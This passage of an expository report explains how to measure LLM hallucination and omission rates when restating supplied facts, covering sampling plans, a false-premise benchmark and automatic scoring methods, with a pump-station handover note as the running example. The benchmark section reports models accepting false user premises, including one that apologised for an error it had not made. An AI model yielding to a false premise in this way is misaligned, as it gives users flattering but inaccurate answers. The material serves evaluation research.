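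Sometimes the required facts are all the facts supplied. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) instructs the model to express every fact it receives and add none, and the same rule applies to the handover note. When the source is a conversation, someone has to choose the denominator. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly omitted 1,712 (3.45%). The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but the two have different denominators. Per note, there were about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, a ninefold difference.

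The 3.45% is a share of all transcript sentences, many of which don't belong in the note, so it also doesn't measure the share of required facts that went missing. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* uses a narrower denominator, the key clinical elements of each case. Five commercial products omitted or misreported 26.3% of these on average. The systems and cases also differed, so the denominator accounts for only part of the gap.

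Researchers who turn structured data into text have long used a single figure for both kinds of error. The *slot error rate* in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) is the number of missing, added, wrong and repeated values divided by the number of values, or slots, supplied. *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) points out that this rate can exceed 1, because a text can contain more errors than there are slots. The rate is therefore not a probability and should not be used in a reliability calculation. Combining the errors also hides a trade-off, since the systems evaluated in the first paper that hallucinated less tended to leave out more.

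### Refusals and very short notes

A model can improve its precision by writing less. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, GPT-4 produced four hallucinations when summarizing intensive-care records, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 produced none, but their summaries also contained fewer factual statements. Measuring completeness shows when this happens, because missing facts count against the model.

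Refusals need similar care. Suppose the pump station's model receives 1,000 records, declines to write a note for 40 of them, and makes a material error in 9 of the other 960. The error rate is 0.9% of the notes written, which seems to meet the assessor's target. But 49 of the 1,000 records, or 4.9%, produced no usable note. The refused records may also be the difficult ones, in which case leaving them out makes the test easier. Vectara, a company that ranks models on summarization, leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate but publishes the share of texts each model summarized.

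A refusal is usually less dangerous than a wrong note, because staff on shift can see that the note is missing and read the record instead. The assessor should therefore count correct, wrong and missing notes separately.

### Counting only the errors that matter

Counting only material errors can change a rate as much as changing the unit does. Suppose that in the batch of 100 notes, all five missing deadlines are material, the two cleaning dates are harmless, and only one of the wrong pressures is material, because it puts the reading below the limit. The error rate per note then falls from 10% to 6%.

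The rate falls much more steeply in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the pilot study of 356 drafted notes mentioned earlier. Hallucinations occurred in 11.5% of the notes and omissions in 18%. When only errors with potentially serious or imminent harm are counted, the figures fall to 2.5% and 2%.

Another approach is to weight errors by severity. Zhou and colleagues deduct 3 points for a minor factual error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a critical error also caps the score at 60 out of 100. They compared this with a flat deduction of 8 points per hallucinated claim, using pairs of answers whose ranking changed once factual errors were counted. Financial experts agreed with the graded score on 66.1% of the pairs and with the flat one on 54.7%, which is a good reason to use weights when choosing between systems. But a weighted score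 treats four minor errors as equal to one major error, and it does not give the probability that a note is dangerous. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read prescriptions, instead reports the number of fabrications in each of three severity tiers, which an assessor can use.

### What a reusable rate has to come with

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, but such rates are hard to compare unless they use the same unit. The 1.47% is a share of sentences. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, used the error categories of Asgari and colleagues and found at least one error in 9 of 11 summaries, or 81.8%. That percentage is more than fifty times as high, but the gap is only about fourfold when both are counted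 per document, with 1.7 hallucinations per summary against 0.4 hallucinated sentences per note. Eleven summaries are too few to say much about even that difference.

Repeated errors can also inflate a count. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) ran the same questions several times under different set-ups, and its 284 confirmed hallucinations came from only 59 distinct claims. Counting all 284 shows how often readers would have met an error in those runs, but overstates how many different errors there are to fix.

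Even the method of averaging changes the rate. For one system that Zhou and colleagues tested, 9.37% of all claims were refuted or impossible to verify, but the figure was 11.10% when they calculated a rate for each question and averaged those rates.

Anyone who wants to reuse a rate therefore needs to know:

- the unit, and the raw counts above and below the line
- how the scorer split the text into claims, and whether a repeated error counted once or every time
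- which facts the restatement had to include
- which errors counted, including true additions, and how severe they had to be
- how many facts and claims a document contained, and how many documents had one error, two errors and so on
- how many inputs led to a refusal or an empty text, and whether the rate includes them
- whether the rate pools all claims or averages over documents

Most of this fits into a short entry for the pump station's batch: "The model wrote 100 notes from 100 records, with no refusals. Each record had ten required facts, and the notes contained 997 claims in total. There were three contradictions, two additions and five omissions, with no more than one error per note. Ten notes had an error, and in six of them the error was material."

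## How is a test set built that resembles the real task?

The 100 handover notes had an error rate of 10% per note, but another batch from the same model could give a very different figure. The rate would probably be higher if the assessor picked records from the station's worst nights, and lower if all 100 came from a calm summer. The right choice of records depends on the purpose of the test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts defining the objective before running the test and analysing the results.

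### Finding faults or estimating a rate

Zhao separates two aims that testers often mix up. In *fault-finding*, which he calls debug testing, they look for failures so that somebody can remove the causes, and they favour hard, varied or suspicious inputs. In *acceptance testing*, they treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether the evidence supports a stated failure rate. He compares the first to a driving instructor, who makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, and the second to an examiner, who follows a fixed protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving.

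For acceptance testing, the assessor needs the station's *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the demands and relevant operating conditions that the system meets in use. A demand is one occasion when the system has to do its job, so here it is one record that needs a note. If *P(x)* is the probability that the next record is *x*, and *r(x)* is the probability that the model makes a material error on that record, then adding up over all possible records gives:

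*failure probability per note = Σ P(x) · r(x)*

Two stations can therefore run the same model with the same instructions and have different failure rates, because their records differ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) bases its assessment method on this dependence, weighting a model's failure probability on each kind of task by how often a particular user needs that kind. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which is true of the handover note as long as the program passes on nothing from earlier shifts.

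Counting faults can badly mislead an assessor about how often a system will fail. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, a tester who finds twenty ways to make the model drop the word "not" has learned a lot about what to fix, but not how often the incoming shift will read a false note.

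In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared replayed conversations with prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. They took a representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour to predict whether each would become more or less common after release. Where the real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations gave the right direction 92% of the time. The chosen prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The study measured misbehaviour rather than the restatement of supplied facts. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

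*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published test sets and found that only 17.1% used random sampling even in part. It illustrates the problem with a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles larger ones. NIST's *New Report* separates *benchmark accuracy*, the score on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. The assessor wants generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of uncertainty because the test questions are only a sample of that population.

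### Testing hard cases more often than they occur

If shifts with several alarms make up 4% of the year, a random sample of 200 records contains only about eight of them, too few to learn much about the notes that matter most. The assessor can instead use *importance sampling*, which here means taking 100 records from those shifts and 100 from the rest, then correcting for the imbalance. If *Q(x)* is the probability of picking record *x* for the test, each result gets the weight *P(x)/Q(x)*, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed notes' weights divided by the total number of notes.

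In this test, a note from a shift with several alarms has a weight of 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, and any other note has a weight of 0.96/0.5 = 1.92. Suppose eight notes from the first group contain a material error and none from the second do. The raw error rate is 4%, but the estimated rate in use is 8 × 0.08/200 = 0.32%. A single error in the second group would raise this estimate to 1.28%, which would miss the assessor's target.

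*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this instability in general terms. Its tests over-sample failures by making the model itself more prone to them. The paper notes that the reweighted estimate varies a lot when a few failures carry most of the weight, and that a sample of practical size can miss some failures altogether. Zhao adds that weighting cannot make up for inputs that nobody tested. For example, if the test contains no record with an empty field, reweighting the results cannot show how the model handles one.

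When failures cluster around particular inputs, importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, created about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of one model, gpt-oss-20b, involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers used a small number of runs to learn which values caused failures, tested those values more often, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. They also included some versions drawn in the ordinary way to keep any weight from becoming extreme. The method cut the number of runs needed for the same precision by a factor of 156 in the best case, but by a factor of less than four in another. They treated every version of a problem as equally likely, so an assessor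 who borrows the method still has to supply the operational profile.

### From a log to a test set

The best source of inputs is the system's own log. The pump station's monitoring program has been producing records for years, so a log exists before the model writes its first note.

Next, someone has to finalize the list of required facts for each record, and should do so before seeing any of the model's notes, because a person who has just read a fluent note without a deadline may well decide that the deadline was not essential. Records of quiet shifts have "none" in the fields for cause and required action, and the list has to specify whether the note must mention this.

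The assessor then divides the records into *strata*, groups that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Length is an obvious basis for these groups, as are the density of numbers, the presence of a negation, and rare conditions such as a failed sensor. The groups have to depend only on the record, so that the assessor can count how often each one occurs in the log. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

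*failure rate = Σ (Nₚ/N) · (sₚ/nₚ)*

Here *Nₚ/N* is the share of all records in stratum *p*, and *sₚ* is the number of failures among the *nₚ* records tested from it. The formula corrects for over-sampling, as the weights above do, and guarantees that every group appears in the test.

People are not very good at predicting what a model will get wrong. Nobody would have picked out 2/7 in advance, and when NIST analysed the results of 22 models on a difficult science test, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the models' errors. Strata based on a bad guess still give a valid estimate, but a less precise one. When a tester has a score that predicts failure but does not fully trust it, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends combining strata, which protect against a bad score, with importance weights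 inside each stratum.

The test also has to use the same instructions, settings and input format as the live system. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In their worst miss, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one kind of misbehaviour 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the test and live environments, such as tools that behaved differently. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

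Part of the test set should stay private. A model trained on the test may reproduce the expected answers, and a developer who adjusts the instructions until every test note is correct has fitted the instructions to those records. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an evaluation programme that keeps its test data away from models for this reason.

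### The geographic-brief benchmark

Perez's test set of neighbourhood descriptions, published in September 2026, is a good example of how to test whether models restate supplied facts faithfully. A program works out which streets a pedestrian can reach within a set distance of a point on a map, then uses open map and population data to compute values such as the number of residents, the density of buildings and the number of shops of each kind. The model receives these values in a short "brief", along with a glossary of the fields. Because code has done all the arithmetic, a scorer can check every figure in the model's answer against a known value.

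The instructions give the model the role of an analyst. It must treat the brief as its source of truth and may use outside knowledge only for what the brief doesn't cover. The model then gets three questions in one conversation. The first asks for facts, the second asks for an assessment, and the third contains a false premise that the brief refutes. The instructions don't warn the model to look out for false premises.

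| Place | In the brief | False premise | Average resistance, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, West Side | no supermarket or grocery store among 119 shops and other amenities | supermarkets are an easy walk away | 65% |
| Paris, near Le Marais | about 26,800 residents per square kilometre | this is one of the city's calmer, less dense corners | 43% |
| Hanoi, Old Quarter | about 40,500 residents per square kilometre | hardly anyone lives here | 14% |

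An answer scores 1 if it rejects the premise using evidence from the brief, 0.5 if it hedges or corrects the premise without that evidence, and 0 if it accepts the premise. Perez ran the conversation ten times in each city, so the maximum is 30. He tested eleven open models, five of them both with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model writes out its reasoning first. This gave sixteen configurations and 1,440 answers. He dropped six answers because a small model had got stuck in a loop.

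A judge model, first compared with a human annotator, sorted every claim by its source and whether it was correct. The table omits both true and false claims from outside the brief. Figures in brackets are for thinking mode.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims correct from the brief | Claims that misread the brief | False-premise score, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 12 | 86% (88%) | 7% (5%) | 23 (22.5) |
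| Qwen3 | 14 | 76% (75%) | 7% (9%) | 20.5 (17.5) |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 75% (77%) | 12% (9%) | 19.5 (20) |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 77% (75%) | 12% (13%) | 11.5 (16.5) |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 71% (69%) | 19% (21%) | 10 (14) |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 71% | 13% | 4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 56% | 19% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 40% | 22% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 66% | 13% | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 59% | 19% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 39% | 31% | 4 (out of 28) |

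A model's family and generation mattered more than its size for resisting the false premise. The smallest Qwen3 did better than every Gemma 3 and Llama model, and Gemma 4 scored almost six times as high as the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Size had a clearer effect on reading. The two smallest models often attached a number to the wrong field, such as presenting the share of ground covered by buildings as a "walkability score". They also tended to write the longest answers, which gave them more room for mistakes.

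The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 described the Chicago brief accurately, but once the user mentioned supermarkets, it apologised in six of the ten runs for an error it had not made. In the Hanoi case, most models used the glossary as evidence against the data. The glossary warns that the resident count *can* be low in commercial districts, but the models restated this as a fact about the Old Quarter. They dropped a condition, which is the same kind of error as leaving out "after isolating P-204".

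Thinking mode made answers take 2.6 to 4.6 times as long and changed the share of correct claims by no more than 2.5 points. It helped the two smallest Qwen3 models resist the premise but made the largest one worse at this. Repeated runs were essential because the same model could reject a premise in one run and accept it in the next, as the largest Qwen3 did in Hanoi in thinking mode.

Perez's test can find faults but can't show how often they would occur in real use, because he chose three places and wrote one misleading question for each, and nobody knows how often real users would ask something similar. The 1,434 remaining answers are also based on only three briefs, and he used small models, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a different system would perform, but the design is easy to reuse with other kinds of supplied facts.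 *VERITYGATE* (2026) uses a similar design for explanations of the output of optimisation software. For each explanation, it lists the names and numbers that the evidence allows, and also checks that each number belongs to the right item.

### Invented or real records

The briefs contain real data and still have exact answers, because the scorer compares the model's text with the brief, not with actual conditions in Hanoi. In many other tasks, test designers have to choose between real data and exact answers.

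Reference answers for real documents are often unreliable. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) examined public test sets for extracting structured data from text and found a substantial number of mistakes in the reference answers of every one. Many apparent model errors were really errors in those answers. RAGTruth's annotators missed most of the unsupported passages. When the target is fewer than one faulty note in a hundred, even a small share of wrong reference answers can outnumber the faulty notes.

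When records are invented, the correct answer is known because the program that produces the record also produces the answer. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) generates the databases of a fictional company in this way. To keep the data from being too tidy, it adds controlled amounts of faulty values and some questions that the data cannot answer. Generated data tends to miss rare values. According to a study the paper cites, even the best generators that imitate a real dataset reproduced only about 40% of them.

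Invented tests can also be too easy. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), seven models did well on invented programming tasks but far worse on code from real projects. Some of the drop may have occurred because the real-code test did not give the models the rest of each project.

A mixture of real and invented cases often works best. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from 491 real questions in the logs of systems that answer from company documents. Cases where the documents contradicted each other or lacked the answer were too rare in the logs, so the researchers created more and had experts check the result. The natural and artificial contradictions were about equally hard for the models on the main measures. An assessor who adds invented cases should make the same comparison, because the result may differ in other settings.

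The pump station's test set can use real records, because a program wrote them and their values are not in dispute. Records need to be invented only for conditions that the log lacks. Changing a single field in a real record, such as P-205 from ready to not ready, keeps the rest realistic, provided that any fields that depend on it change too. Building a test set is harder for a hospital, because a program that generates records cannot determine which facts a patient summary must include.

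### A sampling plan for the handover note

Suppose the station has three years of records, 3,285 in all. The assessor puts each record in the first row of this table that fits it, then draws test records at random from each row.

| Stratum | Records in the log | Share of shifts | Notes to test | What one material error adds to the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more alarms, or an empty field | 131 | 4% | 100 | 0.04 points |
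| Some equipment not ready for use | 230 | 7% | 100 | 0.07 points |
| One alarm | 657 | 20% | 200 | 0.10 points |
| All other shifts | 2,267 | 69% | 600 | 0.12 points |

Most of the test notes still come from quiet shifts. If only 100 did, a single error among them would add 0.69 percentage points to the estimated error rate, and whether the model met a 1% target would depend largely on chance.

The model writes one note per record, with the live instructions and settings, because the assessor would learn less from a second note on the same record than from a note on a new one. If the four rows produced 8, 3, 1 and 1 material errors, the raw rate would be 1.3%, but the estimated rate in use would be about 0.7%. The assessor still has to work out how far off that estimate could be by chance. The assessor should also log which incident each record belongs to, because one blocked filter can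 appear in the records of several shifts.

A separate set of perhaps 60 invented records is used to find faults in cases that three years of operation happened not to produce. Some might contain two readings with the same digits in a different order, such as 8.6 and 6.8, or a deadline after midnight. If operators can add remarks to the record, a few records should contain a false remark, such as "P-205 is back in service" when the program's own field lists the pump as not ready. Each of these records is worth running ten times, because a fault that appears in two runs out of ten is easy to miss in a single run. The estimated rate should exclude these results, since nobody knows how often such records will occur.

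Whoever writes the model's instructions can see the fault-finding set but not the 1,000 acceptance records. If they change the instructions after learning which acceptance notes failed, the assessor has to draw new records for the next test. There are enough quiet-shift records for several rounds. The first row has only 31 unused records left and gains about 44 a year, so the assessor should not use them to test draft instructions.

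## How can a restatement be checked against its source automatically?

The pump station's sampling plan calls for 1,000 handover notes. At five minutes a note, a person would need about 83 hours to compare them with their records, and would have to repeat the work after every change to the model's instructions. Most developers therefore use software for at least part of the scoring.

Take the sentence "Standby pump P-205 is ready for use", which has lost the record's "not". The main scoring methods treat it very differently.

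| Method | Inputs | Output | The lost "not" | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, embedding similarity | the note and a correct reference note | a similarity score | usually misses it | lower the score, but the score doesn't show what is missing |
| Entailment model | the record and each sentence of the note | the probability that the record implies the sentence | should catch it | finds them only if the two texts swap roles |
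| Questions and answers | the record and the note | the share of questions with matching answers | depends on the question | finds them if the questions come from the record |
| Claim splitting | the record and a list of claims from the note | a verdict on each claim | should catch it | misses them |
| Judge model | the record, the note and instructions | a verdict, often with a reason | should catch it | finds them if the instructions list the required facts |
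| Exact matching | the record's values and the note | a list of wrong, missing and unsupported values | misses it without a special rule | finds missing values |

### Word overlap and embedding similarity

ROUGE, a family of overlap measures, dates from 2004. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a text shares with its reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic version, which divides each count by the total number of words or pairs in the reference. If the reference is "Standby pump P-205 is not ready for use", the faulty sentence scores 0.88 on ROUGE-1, because it contains seven of the eight words, and 0.71 on ROUGE-2, because it contains five of the seven pairs.

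ROUGE-1 also ignores word order. In *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026), shuffling a summary's words left its ROUGE-1 score unchanged. A handover note that swapped the time of the reading and the deadline would therefore get a perfect score.

BERTScore, which came later, compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent each token in its context. It pairs each token *x* of one text with the most similar token *y* of the other and averages the similarities:

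*score = (1/n) · Σ max similarity(x, y)*

This lets "halted" count as close to "stopped". But every token in the faulty sentence has a near-identical match in the reference, and the only reference token without a match is "not". *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) cites tests in which such scores fell after other changes to a sentence but stayed relatively high after a negation.

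Numbers cause the same trouble. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a BERTScore of 0.97 for two sentences that differ only in whether revenue rose by 2% or 20%. The measure also rated "4%" as closer to "40%" than to "3.56%". One reason is that the tokenizer breaks 3.56 into pieces, while 4 and 40 are single tokens that the model represents similarly. A version trained on financial documents did no better.

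Both measures take little compute, and researchers still report them, but neither can determine whether a handover note is correct or reliably detect missing content. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that BERTScore handles truncated summaries poorly (*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*).

### Entailment models

An *entailment model* estimates how likely one text is to imply another, contradict it, or do neither. Dropping a "not" turns an implied sentence into a contradicted one, and these models learn to distinguish the two.

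Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models did badly because the models had learned from pairs of single sentences, but researchers gave them whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows a three-sentence summary that an entailment model rated 91% likely to follow from its source, although nothing in the source supported the third sentence. The paper's method compares each summary sentence with every source sentence and keeps the best match for each summary sentence. With this method, the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04.

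The simpler version of SummaC averages these scores, which gives 0.67 and hides the problem again. If the four sentences of a handover note scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, the average would be 0.74, and the note would pass the 0.5 threshold that many scorers use for faithfulness. The assessor should instead use the lowest sentence score, which is the strict rule in another form.

HHEM, a detection model that Vectara sells and also uses for its public ranking, gives each summary one score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The score doesn't show which sentence is at fault.

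The result of a check also depends on how the texts are divided. The first sentence of the handover note combines six facts from different lines of the record, so no single line implies it. Laban and colleagues got some of their worst results when they divided the source into smaller pieces than the summary. The station's record is short enough to check against without dividing it, once a program has turned its fields into sentences.

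SummaC processed about 430 news articles a minute on one graphics card. It checks only what the summary contains, so it misses omissions. The assessor can look for these by reversing the check to test whether the note implies each required fact. For example, a note without a deadline does not imply "The filter must be clean by 10:00."

Notes can score well on all of these measures and still be worse. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared notes by a specially trained Llama 2 with notes that physicians had written for the same emergency patients. The model's notes scored higher on ROUGE-2 (0.322 against 0.088), BERTScore and an entailment measure (0.691 against 0.456). But three emergency physicians who reviewed 50 pairs of notes gave the model's notes lower average marks for correctness, usefulness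 and safety.

This is partly because the reference notes came from the same edited collection as the model's training examples. The physicians also used jargon and added things they knew that were not in the source, which lowered their automatic scores.

### Questions and answers

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a method called QAGS. One model writes questions about the summary, another answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and the score measures how closely the two sets of answers agree. Q², a later variant for dialogue, uses an entailment model to compare the answers.

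Whether this catches the lost "not" depends on the question. The answer to "Is P-205 ready for use?" is yes according to the note and no according to the record. But *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) reports that QAGS and a similar method ask about names and key phrases. That produces questions such as "Which pump is ready for use?", and an answering model that overlooks the "not" in the record might reply "P-205" both times.

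Questions drawn from the summary cannot reveal an omission, because a deadline missing from the summary prompts no question. Some methods therefore draw questions from the source, and QuestEval draws them from both. Question-based methods are slow, and the two that Laban and colleagues timed processed 23 and 34 articles a minute. The pump station could save much of this effort by having a person write ten fixed questions, one for each required fact.

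### Splitting a note into claims

Checking each claim in a long sentence separately makes it easier to find an error when the rest of the sentence is right. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary saying that some airlines blame the weather and labour disputes, which they say they cannot control, but that experts disagree. One of its four claims is wrong, because the expert in the source agreed about the weather.

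FActScore (2023) applied this to model-written biographies. A biography of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 facts, and checking each fact against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) instructs a model to account for entity, metric, value and time when splitting financial answers. The pressure reading in the handover note fits this format well, as "P-204, discharge pressure, 8.6 bar, 04:10".

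*MiniCheck* made the comparisons much cheaper by training a small model to do them. GPT-4 wrote training documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences taken together. A second version of each document omitted one of those sentences, so it no longer supported the claim. The trained model scores each claim and counts it as supported if the score is above 0.5. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 in computing time, compared with $107 for GPT-4 at the prices of the time.

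In the same experiments, splitting sentences multiplied the cost by two to four and did not consistently improve accuracy over checking them whole. Splitting still helps to locate an error, which the assessor's coding sheet requires. But a model usually does the splitting, and it can make mistakes. If it shortens "Clean the filter after isolating P-204" to "Clean the filter", the scorer will not check the instruction to isolate P-204 first.

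### Judge models

A judge model needs no special training for the task. It receives the source, the restatement and instructions, and it returns a verdict. In Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, the judges were GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure is short:

1. The instructions define a hallucination as information that the article does not support.
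2. The judge receives the article and the summary.
3. It writes a reason for its judgment.
4. It copies out the first hallucinated words it finds, or writes "none".
5. A program counts the summary as hallucinated unless the answer is "none".

For the faulty handover sentence, the judge should quote "is ready for use" and point to the record's entry for P-205. The quotation makes the verdict easy for a person to check. The judge stops at the first error, so this version can count faulty notes but not the errors in them. It also isn't told to look for omissions, so it would pass a note that leaves out the deadline. The station's assessor would need to add the ten required facts to its instructions and ask about each.

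Pham and colleagues used three models as judges, gave each the source, the text and a list of error types, and took a majority vote. All three agreed 79.2% of the time on whether a step was faithful. Each extra judge adds a model call per note, and voting doesn't correct for blind spots that the judges share.

A judge that does not see the source cannot assess faithfulness, so its preferences cannot replace checking a note against its record. In *VERITYGATE*, GPT-4o compared pairs of explanations of a credit card recommendation and chose the one it judged more useful, without seeing the evidence behind them. It picked whichever explanation came first in 83% of 300 calls, and on average it preferred explanations written from less evidence.

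### Exact matching of known values

When the source is a set of fields, a program can look up many of the facts directly. This is the most useful check for the pump station, since a wrong digit or unit is easy for a reader to miss and trivial for code to compare. The program works in five steps:

1. Put values into a standard form. *POLAR-Bench* (2026), for instance, standardises dates, sums of money, identifiers, spacing and punctuation before it looks for required values in a text.
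2. Extract the numbers, units, names, dates and times from the note.
3. Compare in both directions, to find missing values as well as invented ones.
4. Check the role of each value, for example by looking for "discharge pressure" next to 8.6.
5. Recalculate any total or difference that the note gives.

Applied to the handover record, this would give the following results:

| In the note | Result |
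|---|---|
| "860 kPa" | matches, because 860 kPa is 8.6 bar |
| "8.6 psi" | wrong, because 8.6 psi is about 0.59 bar |
| "6.8 bar" | not in the record |
| "Clean the filter by 04:10" | in the record, but as the time of the reading |
| "0.6 bar above the limit" | not in the record, but correct: 8.6 − 8.0 = 0.6 |
| "P-205 is ready for use" | no error found |

The last row shows the method's weakness. P-205 is a real tag, and the sentence contains no other value to compare, so the check finds no error. The assessor can add a rule that the words "not ready for use" must appear in the same sentence as P-205 whenever the record has that status. This rule would also reject the correct sentence "P-205 is out of service", so the model's instructions should prescribe the wording.

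A program that accepts rounded values might let 8.04 bar become 8.0 bar, which hides that the pressure was above the 8.0 limit. Approximate spelling matches are helpful for people's names but dangerous for equipment tags, because "P-204" and "P-205" differ by only one character.

The matching in *VERITYGATE* is too strict in one way and too loose in another. The model has to list the numbers and names behind each claim, and a program checks this list against the evidence. The program rejected 2400.0 because the evidence had 2400.00. It also accepted a sentence with an unsupported phrase, because the model had left the phrase off its list and the program checked only the list.

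GPT-4o-mini had one chance to correct its claims, and 72% still failed. Nearly all the failures involved citing the wrong kind of evidence, which doesn't necessarily make a claim false. The assessor therefore cannot treat such a rejection rate as an error rate.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system to check reports on damaged medical devices. It compares dates, numbers and identifiers by pattern, so that 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024, and scores free text by similarity. In tests with planted errors, the patterns caught 83% of false values and 90% of missing ones, while the similarity scores caught 72% of false statements and 65% of missing ones. The patterns missed some false values because they match only the formats their author thought of.

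Matching rarely takes too long to be practical. *VERITYGATE* typically checked an explanation with 14 claims in about nine microseconds, whereas the similarity scoring in Sigloch and Benzmüller's system took 16.6 seconds per chapter.

### The July 2026 test on RAGTruth

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) published a small program with *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* that anyone can use to test this kind of matching. It looks for an exact match for each value and then an approximate one, checks the arithmetic, and combines the results into a score. They work for FlowX.AI, which sells software for building AI systems, and the program is a simplified version of part of its product.

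Their worked example, for an invoice total, also scores the value's role. An exact match is worth 0.30, a position next to the right label 0.40, a valid format 0.15 and a plausible size 0.15. A correct total of €1,234.56 scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, it loses the points for exact match and position, and the score drops to 0.30. By the same weights, a handover note that gave the 8.0 bar limit as the measured pressure would score 0.60, because the number is in the record but next to the wrong label.

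The test used the RAGTruth responses described earlier. Răduță and colleagues chose the threshold using 15,090 responses and applied it to 2,700 others, 900 for each task. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table, and a perfect scorer has an *F1* of 1.

| Task | Faulty responses that the program flagged | Flagged responses that were faulty | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business overviews from records | 95.2% | 65.4% | 0.776 |
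| News summaries | 47.5% | 26.6% | 0.341 |
| Answers from passages | 91.2% | 20.7% | 0.338 |
| All | 84.2% | 41.5% | 0.556 |

Matching is clearly a weak detector for free text, as Răduță and colleagues conclude, but their conclusion that it is a strong one for structured records is doubtful. Their figures imply that about 64% of the business overviews were faulty and that the program flagged about 94% of all overviews, including roughly nine in ten of the correct ones. Flagging every overview would give an F1 of 0.78, which is as good as the program's.

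Some of these false alarms may have been real errors, because RAGTruth's annotators missed so many. The overviews also paraphrase their records freely, and a matching program can mistake unfamiliar wording for an invented fact. It can also miss an error that involves no value, such as turning "onions" into "cooked onions". The handover note should suit matching better because it has few values and a fixed format, but the station would have to test this.

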